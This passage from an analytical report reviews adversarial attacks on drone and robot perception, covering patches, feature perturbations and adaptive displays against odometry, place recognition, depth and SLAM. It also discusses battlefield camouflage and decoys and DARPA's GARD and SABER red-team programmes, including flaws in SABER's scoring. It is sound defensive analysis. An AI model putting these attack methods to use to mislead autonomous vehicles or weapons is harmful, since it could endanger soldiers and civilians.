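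The pattern did matter in the short simulated flights, though. Random patterns slightly reduced the error, so the computed one did more than cover part of the view. The patch also had to be very large. The main one was 30 metres square and filled 22 percent of the picture on average. With a patch about 19 metres square, the error on unseen flights was only 1.2 times its normal level. A patch would have to be 300 metres wide to fill 22 percent of the picture from 500 metres.

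The simulated drone had no inertial sensors to check the camera against, although the team gave the network the true length of each movement. The experiment therefore shows how far an attack can distort a network's motion estimates, but not how much of that error would remain in a drone's position estimate after a filter had combined data from several sensors.

Visual odometry that tracks image features with conventional geometry instead of a trained network is also vulnerable. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori simulated a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction, and it caused serious errors in this kind of odometry. The software computes the camera's own motion from how the picture shifts, so the moving content directly distorts the result.

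### False places on a stored map

*Visual place recognition* is the closest civilian counterpart to terrain matching. A neural network converts each picture to a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with the lists for stored pictures whose positions are known. It uses the position of the most similar stored picture as its position estimate.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) attacked this method using recordings of a car driving through Oxford. Pictures from a sunny day served as the map, and the views to locate were 3,876 pictures from an overcast day. The team used one network, MixVPR, to compute faint changes to the overcast pictures, and gave the same altered pictures to three other networks. A match counted as correct if it was within 3 metres.

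| Network | Correct matches, original | Correct matches, attacked | Mean error, original | Mean error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR, used to compute the attack | 86% | 25% | 3 m | 354 m |
| NetVLAD | 68% | 46% | 104 m | 339 m |
| AP-GeM | 71% | 60% | 51 m | 118 m |
| SALAD | 85% | 68% | 1.8 m | 2.4 m |

The attack depends heavily on knowledge of the network, as it did for the FlyTrap umbrellas. MixVPR lost 62 percentage points, and the other networks lost between 11 and 22. Even in those results the attacker had an advantage, because the team used each picture's true location to compute the changes.

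MixVPR's median error under attack was 8 metres. The mean was 354 metres because a few matches were wrong by up to 3.7 km. A filter with the worked example's 5.5-metre limit would reject those distant matches, and also a match that was wrong by 8 metres. The drone would lose many of its position fixes, much as it does under satellite jamming, but the attack would seldom give it a false position. The attack could do so more often once the filter's uncertainty had grown enough for it to accept an 8-metre error.

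In separate tests, Malone and colleagues altered the lists of numbers directly. Random changes had little effect, but copying numbers from other places on the stored map caused large errors. An attacker would need to read the map and interfere with the data inside the vehicle. A captured drone might supply the map if the attacker got past the encryption, but it wouldn't give access to the data inside another drone in flight.

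### An attack aboard a robot and a drone

The most recent experiment did use moving vehicles. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, target software that compresses each picture's description into a short code so a small onboard computer can search its map quickly. Compression groups similar descriptions, and the attack pushes a description into another group. The attacker knows the network and the table of groups.

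On a standard collection of street pictures, the attack lowered the share of correct first matches from 85 to 47 percent with 32-bit codes. The paper's text gives 37 percent, but its results table shows that this figure is for a 16-bit code. Also, taken literally, the formula for one version of the attack would make the attacked code more like the original, when the attack is meant to make it less alike. These errors are reason for some caution about the paper's numbers, although a misprint in a formula doesn't necessarily mean that the software was wrong.

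The team then ran the attack outdoors on a ground robot and a drone. Each vehicle compared ten camera frames a second with a map of 500 pictures, and software on its computer added the disturbance once a second. Position error, measured against GPS, was largest under the strongest version of the attack. The paper doesn't report whether either vehicle missed its destination.

The drone's flight makes the test look more realistic than it is. The scene contained no physical pattern, so the test did not measure the effects of distance, light or angle, the factors that made RAND's patches on the Jeep fail. An attacker who can run software on the drone's computer could also do far more direct damage than corrupting its map.

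### Wrong distances and lost maps

A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so some robots use a network to estimate it from the picture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, made such networks estimate that chosen objects were three to four times farther away than they really were. A car at 20 metres, for example, appeared to be 80 metres away. *SAAM* (2023) describes a patch that either changes an object's estimated distance or makes the object blend into its surroundings.

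These results are for depth networks rather than drones in flight, but similar errors could affect a drone. A drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away has two seconds to turn, but if its network estimates the distance as 80 metres, it appears to have eight. A depth error can also affect the position estimate, because the same movement shifts nearby objects more in the image than distant ones. If a network made the whole scene appear four times as far away as it is, odometry that relied on it would compute four times the true movement. An error in the depth of a single car would affect the position estimate much less, because it would be inconsistent with the rest of the scene.

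Some robots build a map while they work out their position on it, a method called *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM). Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked a system in which a network picks out distinctive points and conventional software does the rest. They had no access to that network, so they used an unrelated photo-labelling network to compute faint changes to recorded indoor video.

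The paper's headline figure, that a moderate attack made the system lose track in as many as 76 percent of frames, comes from one of five recordings. At the attack strength the team used for much of its analysis, the system lost track in 27 and 39 percent of frames on two recordings, and in almost none on two others filmed around desks. Under the strongest attack, it lost track in 96 percent of frames on one desk recording and still in none on the other. The team suggests that objects on the desks gave the software more to track. If so, navigating under attack would be harder in an open field or on a snow-covered plain.

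A lost frame is less dangerous than a false position, because the software reports no position and the drone can switch to another sensor or turn back. The same study also found false positions. In a recording from a camera moving around a room, the average position error rose from 16 to 63 centimetres, though part of the increase comes from lost frames, for which the team assumed the camera had stayed where it was last tracked.

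The experiments differ most in how the false input reached the system.

| Experiment | How the false input arrived | Effect on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Texas trial, 2012 | Radio signal through the air | A flying drone descended |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, city | Patch in a simulated scene | A simulated drone changed course |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, arena | Patch apparently added to recorded drone video | None |
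| Malone and colleagues | Altered recordings | None |
| Gkeka and colleagues | Altered recordings | None |
| Li and Shang | Software on the vehicle's computer | Position errors on a moving robot and drone |

Only the oldest trial misled a flying drone's navigation from outside the aircraft, and it involved no learned perception. FlyTrap also changed the path of real drones from outside, but it did so by misleading their trackers, and at much shorter range.

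### How long an error lasts

An error in a position estimate can outlast the deception that caused it, because the estimator computes each position from the previous one. A detector that examines each frame separately can recover as soon as the deceptive pattern leaves the picture. Suppose a false measurement moves the position estimate by 2 metres and the deception then stops. If genuine position fixes continue and the gain K stays at 0.5, each fix halves the error, leaving about 6 centimetres after five fixes. If the drone has only odometry, which measures movement rather than position, the 2-metre error remains for the rest of the flight. A heading error is worse because it makes the position error grow with every metre flown.

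Gkeka and colleagues observed this delay in the room recording. When they altered only 39 percent of the frames, the average error was almost as large as when they altered all of them. Much of the error appeared late in the recording, after the frames that had caused it.

An attacker can exploit this accumulation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put a display on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of a self-driving car. The attacker changes the pattern on the display according to how the car responds, and each pattern adds a small steering error. In simulation, the attack diverted the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes while the car continued to drive normally. The team also tested the attack on a model car. The target was a network that drives directly from camera images, not a state estimator. The attacker also had to stay in front of the target,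 which would be difficult if the target were an attack drone. Still, the result shows that small errors can add up without an obvious failure to alert anyone.

### What independent sensors can correct

The best protection is a measurement that the same deception can't affect. In the worked example, the false camera reading moved the estimate by 2 metres. Adding an unaffected sensor with R = 4 reduces the shift to 1.3 metres. If the network wrongly assigns the camera R = 1, the shift is 2.7 metres even with the second sensor. The filter then gives the camera four times the weight of the other sensor, so overconfidence in the camera also weakens the protection from a second sensor.

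Two navigation methods can use different software and still depend on the same sensor. Visual odometry and terrain matching, for example, may share one camera, and snow, smoke or a large pattern could mislead both. These do not affect an inertial sensor, but it is precise only for a short time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. An inertial sensor can therefore reveal a sudden false jump in the position estimate, but not a slow drift over a long flight. Air pressure gives an independent measure of height, which would have contradicted the false climb at White Sands, but it does not measure horizontal position.

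A system can also try to detect that it is under attack. Malone and colleagues simulated a robot that changed speed when an alarm reported an attack, in an environment where one speed was much safer than the other. An alarm that caught 75 percent of attacks and gave false alarms on 25 percent of unaltered pictures typically halved the mean position error but hardly changed the largest errors. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because the simulation decided at random for each picture whether the alarm went off, while a real alarm that misses a deception once will probably miss it again in the next frame. The same problem weakens RAND's calculation for patches.

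The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) calls research on attacks against navigating robots "relatively limited". None of these experiments used a military estimator. A weapon with better inertial sensors than a consumer drone could reject many of the false measurements, but on a long flight under jamming, the uncertainty in its estimates would grow and its filter would accept larger errors.

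## Observations from the battlefield

By 29 May 2026, Ukrainian social-media channels had published photographs of a Russian KamAZ truck painted in black and white stripes. A post from that day, reproduced in Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026), describes the paint as reportedly meant to hinder the Hornet attack drone. More photographs followed within days. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, broad zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

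The photographs show that some Russian units painted some trucks, but they establish little more than that. Nobody appears to have published a count of the painted trucks. Lenta.ru reported that soldiers had begun to experiment, citing a Telegram channel rather than the defence ministry. The purpose of the paint is more certain, because pro-Russian bloggers say it is meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones.

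### Why the stripes might work

The stripes resemble *dazzle camouflage*, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope, though it didn't hide the ship. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military analysis site, considers the Russian copy pointless. Its analysts, cited in UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* (2026), argue that machine vision works on an entirely different principle from an optical rangefinder, and that dazzle only made sense for large ships at long distances.

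The original purpose doesn't carry over, but the paint could work for a different reason. RFE/RL notes that forest green and the letter "Z", which marks Russian vehicles in the invasion, would be obvious cues for a detector to learn. Paint can cover both. De Cubber said the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on the detector's performance if the training images contained no such patterns. Humphreys gives the same explanation, calling the trucks "out of distribution". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, uses "brittleness" for a network's reliance on very specific features, which an unexpected pattern can obscure.

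Neither man reports testing a Ukrainian detector on a striped truck, so their explanations cover how the stripes might work but not how well. According to a Telegraph report relayed in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment. That much footage probably includes trucks in mud, snow and shadow, which may have taught the network to rely more on shape than on colour. The stripes don't change a truck's size or proportions, so the network might still detect it. However, even random patterns on cars sharply lowered a detector's mAP in Woo and Lee's digital tests, though these were patches rather than paint on a whole truck.

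Any benefit from the paint depends on when the drone needs to recognise the truck. Newdick presumes that the paint is meant to prevent detection by a drone searching by itself, not to evade one that is already attacking. Once an operator has locked on, a simple tracker can follow the truck without classifying it. Bold stripes might help such a tracker by giving it strong contrasts. The paint should therefore matter most against drones that search for trucks or flag them to an operator, but how much of this the Hornet does is disputed.

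### Thermal cameras and human eyes

The zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks in Ukraine would offer very little protection if drones detected the trucks mainly by thermal camera, according to Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace-research institute. Her objection was that a thermal camera records heat, and an engine gives off the same heat whatever the colour of the truck. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, she said in a France 24 report, reprinted by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*.

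Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told France 24 that the result depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. White paint stays cooler in sunshine than dark green, so a faint version of the pattern could show up in a thermal image. Because the Hornet's maker doesn't disclose its specifications, outsiders can't tell which camera its detector relies on.

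People can see a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. An Economist article from July, published in Spanish by Infobae, points out that human operators still fly most combat drones remotely and that the markings would hardly fool them. The stripes may therefore put a truck at greater risk from ordinary FPV drones.

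The balance could be different on roads far behind the front, where an operator supervising several Hornets may never look at a truck the software missed.

Newdick also suggests that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This might work at the front, but it's riskier on the roads that the Hornet patrols, which civilians also use. Marijan warned that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern could flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. Vesti.bg mentions that British test cars are often painted in zebra-like patterns to conceal new designs from competitors. Striping a military truck is lawful camouflage, unlike marking it with a red cross, but drones trained to look for stripes could still endanger civilians.

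Statements from both sides add little. On 3 June, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint would not stop his forces from burning the trucks. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He gave no figures, and a commander would have reason to discourage the paint whether or not it worked. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 also doubted that it would affect modern algorithms, but said only combat experience could settle the question. His view is more persuasive than Kolesnyk's because it goes against his own side's interest, but he had no data either.

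Some press reports went beyond the evidence. Life.ru's *В США впечатлились грузовиками-зебрами ВС РФ* said that the paint could "blind" autonomous drones and that The War Zone had assessed its effectiveness, but the article it cites, by Newdick, says that the paint's effectiveness "remains to be seen".

### Repainting and retraining

RFE/RL treated the swirling design as a possible sign that the cycle of retraining and repainting Humphreys predicts had already begun. But Newdick's article shows that both designs were in circulation by 1 June, three days after the post that named the Hornet. That leaves little time for Ukraine to collect images, retrain its models and install them, and for Russian units to notice and repaint, so two units may simply have painted their trucks differently.

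The evidence for retraining comes from Brave1. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too". The Economist later reported Brave1's claim that Ukraine was adapting faster. The claim is plausible, but Brave1 didn't give dates, detection rates or the number of drones updated. Retraining also doesn't show that the stripes ever worked, since a sensible developer would add them to the training images as a precaution.

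Ukraine discovered the disguise almost immediately because it is conspicuous and people posted photographs of it online. Many deceptions are harder to discover quickly. RAND found that retraining could restore a radar detector's performance, but that discovering an attack might take a long and unpredictable time.

A disguise also becomes easier to counter as it spreads, because reconnaissance flights supply more examples for developers to train on. Painting stripes on only a few trucks would limit those examples, but it would also leave the other trucks unprotected. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough painted trucks. Developers can also create examples before then by painting a truck of their own or generating pictures by computer.

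Suppose Ukraine needs 14 days to update its drones after each new pattern appears, and Russia changes the pattern every 60 days. Even if each pattern worked perfectly until the update, it would protect the trucks less than a quarter of the time. To stay protected, Russian units would have to repaint all their trucks every two weeks, while Ukraine would only have to distribute one new file for each model it uses.

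That calculation assumes that each update fixes the problem without causing another. Newdick doubts that anyone knows how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. He cites a warning from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern arrived. If so, painting new patterns could still use up engineering time that costs more than the paint. Marijan describes this as the logic of attrition, in which an army accumulates small advantages and forces its enemy to keep adapting.

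New America, a Washington think tank, lists a faster "adaptation battle" among six trends that are changing military deception. Kahn describes how the spread of drones in Ukraine led to more jamming, which pushed developers towards autonomy. Jamming also led Ukraine back to an older method, guiding some FPV drones through a fibre-optic cable. A pilot can still control such a drone despite the jamming, so a disguise that fools only software is of little use against it.

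### Tyres on parked bombers

Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. In August 2023, satellite photographs showed car or truck tyres covering the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 strategic bombers at Engels-2, an air base in southern Russia. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared signature and confuse cruise missiles that compare their view with a stored image, but said it was unknown how well this worked.

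In September 2024, during a discussion of AI models and their data, Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her job makes this better evidence than a blogger's guess, and she may have known of tests that she couldn't discuss. But she didn't name a model or a missile, or say how much detection fell.

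Reports soon overstated Moore's remark. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented it as confirmation of Russia's purpose. By 2026, Libertad Digital was reporting that CENTCOM officials had confirmed that the tyres confused the vision models of Ukrainian cruise missiles. Moore's words support neither claim, because a model's difficulty with a picture does not show what the Russian air force intended or what happened to an actual missile.

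It is also uncertain whether the tyres were meant to defeat a neural network, and photographs of the aircraft can't settle the question. The Tomahawk used image-matching guidance decades before modern neural networks. Tyres could spoil such a match by making the aircraft look different from the stored picture. If the missile instead carried a trained detector, the tyres would be a disguise like the stripes, making the aircraft look unlike the detector's training images.

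The long use of tyres is also only weak evidence that they work. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* calls their effectiveness "anyone's guess" but says Russia is unlikely to abandon them. Old tyres cost so little that an air force might reasonably keep using them even if it thought they had only a small chance of saving a bomber. The same reasoning applies to white paint.

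Russia has also used visual deception elsewhere. It has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to lure missiles onto empty concrete, and shaded warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes. The Economist reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. None of these reports includes measurements of how well the paint worked.

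### Decoy drones that don't need to fool a network

The evidence is stronger for deception that works on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its attacks on Ukraine since 2024. The foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya decoys each carry a *Luneburg lens*, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and so gives a small drone a much stronger echo. This echo is similar enough to that of an armed Shahed or Geran drone that air defences treat the decoy as a threat.

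The radar correctly measures a real echo from a real object, but the measurement doesn't contain enough information to separate the two kinds of drone. The deception therefore doesn't require an error by a neural network, and a human crew or a conventional computer program would face the same problem.

Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks. He puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If defenders fired one $500,000 missile at each of 100 drones, half of them decoys, they would spend $50 million, including $25 million on decoys that cost Russia less than $500,000 in total.

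Decoy drones can draw missile fire even when the crew knows that some of the drones are unarmed. If half the drones are armed and the crew can't tell which, firing a $500,000 missile at each one still makes financial sense whenever an armed drone would cause more than $1 million in damage on average. Stripes painted on a truck, by contrast, stop protecting it as soon as the detector recognises them.

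Defenders can instead make it cheaper to shoot at a decoy by mistake. Maurin says the unequal costs explain why Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. If each Sting hit its target, shooting down all 100 drones would cost $250,000, half the price of one missile. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

These figures support an economic argument better than they establish a battlefield result. Maurin doesn't count the missiles Ukraine has fired at decoys, or the armed drones that got through because the defenders had run short of missiles. Still, the decoys' construction, price and large numbers all support that argument, and this evidence is stronger than any yet available for the stripes.

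### Deceiving people and deceiving classifiers

Maurin's own experience of deception involved people. On 5 January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, he radioed a false call for help, pretending to be in a nearby trench. His unit knew that Russian forces were listening, but not who held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two armed men and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out to investigate. Maurin's unit could see that the call had changed the enemy's behaviour, and it learned who held the trench.

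Maurin now argues that armies should aim such deception at the whole chain of sensors, classification software and decisions, not only at enemy commanders. A decoy might give the software a false picture, or at least use up its capacity and analysts' attention before they rejected it. But he calls both outcomes hypotheses, and writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and would profit if armies believed that decoys fooled classifiers, so his admission that nobody has shown this is more credible.

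US Army plans rely more on established effects than on Maurin's hypotheses. On 12 October 2026, Colonel Timothy Price, commander of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, described how drones and ground robots might help soldiers break through a minefield. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors*, cheap drones would first fly into the enemy's area to provoke it into switching on radars and jammers, which US forces could locate and attack once they were transmitting. Ground robots carrying decoy transmitters would then imitate preparations for a breakthrough in one place while the real one happened elsewhere.

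The ideas came out of Project Flytrap, an Army counter-drone experiment unrelated to the umbrella attack of the same name. Price was presenting concepts, not a programme or a named product, but *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) describes deception as becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Provoking air defences into revealing themselves is an old tactic, but the decoys are now cheap enough to lose.

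Price's plan could succeed without deceiving any learned component, because a radar gives away its position when it transmits, whether a person or a machine decided to switch it on. Army doctrine also focuses on people, and the field manual quoted in the U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* defines deception as deliberately misleading the enemy's decision-makers. The article connects deception with networks that rapidly detect and classify targets, but the physical decoys it describes are meant to mislead human analysts.

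### What would show that the stripes work

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of how often attacks succeed against striped and unstriped trucks. Both groups would have to face the same drones, running the same software, at similar times of day and in similar weather. Otherwise, a difference might have another cause. For example, a unit careful enough to paint its trucks might also drive at night or carry better jammers.

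Such a comparison would also need many attacks. The table shows how many attacks on each kind of truck researchers would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming drones hit 70 percent of the unstriped trucks they attack.

| Illustrative strike rate on striped trucks | Attacks needed on each kind of truck |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 360 |
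| 50% | about 95 |
| 35% | about 30 |

The count of attacks would have to include flights in which the drone never detected the truck. If researchers counted only the dives that followed a detection, they would leave out the failures the paint is supposed to cause.

The public record falls far short of these requirements. Vesti.bg reports that Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war through open sources, geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The first striped trucks didn't appear until near the end of that month, and the report doesn't separate vehicles by paint. Even if 5 percent of the vehicles in a later sample of that size had stripes, that would be only six or seven vehicles. Simply comparing May with June wouldn't help much either. Ukraine's medium-range strikes had quadrupled between February and May, so a further change in losses could reflect the number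 of drones rather than the paint.

Videos of burning trucks show hits, and hardly anyone publishes footage of a drone flying past a truck that it failed to recognise. A video of one destroyed striped truck shows only that the stripes don't always protect a truck. Researchers could learn more from a large collection of videos if they also knew what share of the trucks on the same roads had stripes. If 10 percent of trucks had stripes but only 5 percent of destroyed trucks did, a striped truck would be a little under half as likely to be destroyed as an unstriped one. This assumes that both were equally exposed to drones and that their destruction was equally likely to appear on video.

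Logs from recovered drones could show why an attack failed. A good log would record whether the detector reported the target and with what confidence, whether the tracker kept following it, and whether the operator rejected it. Analysts can't distinguish those causes from jamming or gunfire using strike rates alone. However, recovered drones are not a representative sample of all drones flown, because those that explode on their targets leave less to examine.

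Ukraine's developers could measure how the stripes affect detection more clearly, without waiting for combat data. They could film a striped and an unstriped KamAZ from the same drone on the same road, then run the current detector on both recordings. This would not measure the effect on the whole attack. After retraining the detector, they could repeat the test to measure how much of any loss in detection they had recovered.

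Matched strike rates and relevant drone logs do not appear to be public. Ukrainian developers may well have run the filmed comparison, but they would have good reason not to publish its results.

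## Official testing programmes and the defences they examine

A government can run the same vehicle over the same ground with and without a deception, which nobody can do at the front. Two DARPA programmes have taken on parts of that work. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) looked for defences that would protect neural networks in general, and SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) uses a red team to attack whole vehicles.

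### GARD and the problem of narrow defences

When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it complained that existing defences covered only specific attacks chosen in advance. A filter that removes one kind of noise, for example, can do very well in its developer's own tests against that noise, but an enemy who learns about the filter can switch to a different attack. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, describes a search for defences against broad categories of attack and for a theory of why networks are vulnerable.

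The agency also thought that researchers measured robustness badly, so GARD's teams built Armory, a virtual test platform. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can use it to run a defence against known attacks in realistic scenarios, then change the scenario and repeat the test. GARD also produced APRICOT, a set of images for studying how physical patches affect detectors, and a set of "test dummies" from Google, each representing a common approach to defence. All of these are public.

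Armory makes it harder to overstate how well a weak defence works, but a defence that survives every attack in its library may still fail against a new attack designed by someone who has studied that defence. Virtual tests also leave out much of what weakened RAND's printed patches on the Jeep.

By March 2024 the GARD programme was winding down. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Budget documents from the same period still described current defences as "brittle", which is consistent with Turek's claim because even the best available defence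 may break easily. Turek gave no error rates, and the transfer doesn't show that any weapon uses the tools.

### What SABER set out to learn

In March 2025 DARPA invited companies and universities to join its SABER programme. The invitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that earlier research gives only an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. On a battlefield the attacker must gain access to the system and then cope with weather, glare and a moving camera. DARPA called the operational risks largely unknown because nobody knew how far the damage would fall short of the laboratory figures.

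Testing one attack method at a time could also understate the risk. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an enemy might combine methods. He also told SIGNAL Media, for *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that researchers have focused too much on the model itself. SABER's red team may also interfere with the sensors, the data used for retraining and the computers that deliver a new model to the vehicle.

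SABER's red team may break into a computer to corrupt the vehicle's perception, but it may not take over the steering. This rule suits DARPA's aim of measuring attacks on AI components, but it limits what the results can show. A commander would also want to know whether the enemy could do better with smoke, jamming or a gun. SABER doesn't make that comparison, so it won't test RAND's claim that cheaper methods often work better.

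### The ground-vehicle and drone exercises

SABER has two exercises of nine months each.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Ordinary camera, probably a thermal one too |
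| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Both exercises consist of week-long experiments in their first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, a government team attacks with existing tools to establish a baseline. Contractors then supply better tools for each later experiment. Other research groups provide the vehicles. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one prospective bidder asked whether the red team would have to defeat all the sensors on vehicles from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. The agency answered without correcting the assumption that the team would attack RACER vehicles.

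The red team will work with different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably gives an attacker even less information than black-box access. Public experiments have produced conflicting results on how much an attacker gains from knowing the model, and SABER could measure this on a moving vehicle.

DARPA also plans to vary how noticeable an attack is and to assess its effect on a *human on the loop*, a person who supervises the system and can step in. Few of the public experiments include such a person. An attack that confuses the software but alarms the supervisor may achieve less than a weaker one that goes unnoticed.

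The main measures, including average speed, are less informative than the design. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes perception software that makes a vehicle more cautious when it is uncertain. If a red team's strange pattern makes such a vehicle slow down, the vehicle has behaved sensibly, but its average speed still falls. A vehicle that mistakes a ditch for flat ground has made a dangerous error, but its speed does not drop until it falls in.

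The drone measure has a more serious gap. A single mission success rate would not distinguish a drone that fails by flying past a truck from one that fails by hitting a bus, which could harm the people inside. The organisers may well record this difference separately.

### How SABER scores an attack

The programme measures the red team's effectiveness with one number:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

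P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights that add to 1. An attack that does more damage, takes less time or costs less lowers the sum and so raises R.

The next table gives R for four invented attacks, first with equal weights and then with 80 percent of the weight on P and 10 percent each on time and cost.

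| Illustrative attack | P | T | C | R, equal weights | R, mostly P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves performance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Does more damage | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Halves performance, in half the time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Does nothing, at once and for free | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, doing nothing scores better than halving the vehicle's speed. Sensible weights avoid this absurd result, but DARPA has not published the weights, and they may differ between the two exercises. The agency will also wait until after the baseline tests to decide how to scale time and cost. Scores for the ground vehicle and the drone will therefore not be comparable.

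DARPA expects R to rise above its baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. An increase from 2.7 to 3.3, or 22 percent, would meet the target for the third. With equal weights, the red team could achieve that increase by doing more damage or just by working faster. The targets are a fair test of whether contractors are improving their tools, but meeting them would be weak evidence of how vulnerable the vehicle is.

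The slides from the programme's launch event, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), call 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/R is the weighted sum, which falls as attacks improve. When P drops from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example, 1/R falls from 0.37 to 0.30, although the vehicle is in more danger. The solicitation, published on the same day, does not equate 1/R with risk and tells the red team to maximise R.

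The slide most likely has the relationship backwards. 1/R is high when the system keeps working and the attacker has to spend a lot of time and money, so it is closer to a measure of resistance. R rises with risk, but it leaves out how likely an enemy is to try the attack and how much harm a failure would do.

The slides' entry for drones also conflicts with their definition of P, because it uses the mission failure rate in place of performance under attack. Suppose a drone completes 80 percent of its missions normally and 40 percent under attack. By definition, P is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. With the failure rate, P would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and a stronger attack would raise P and lower the red team's score. The solicitation defines P as a ratio of performance between zero and one, which rules out using the failure rate.

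### Contracts, schedule and missing results

DARPA originally told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts came later. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May and named Scientific Systems Company as a member of its team. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists an award of about $4.7 million dated 1 February 2026 without naming the recipient. If that is a separate contract, the known total is about $12.6 million.

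If the programme's 24 months are counted from February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Even if the programme had started in November 2025 as planned, the drone tests would not begin until December 2026. Unless DARPA has changed the order of the exercises, SABER was partway through its ground tests by October 2026 and had not yet tested a drone.

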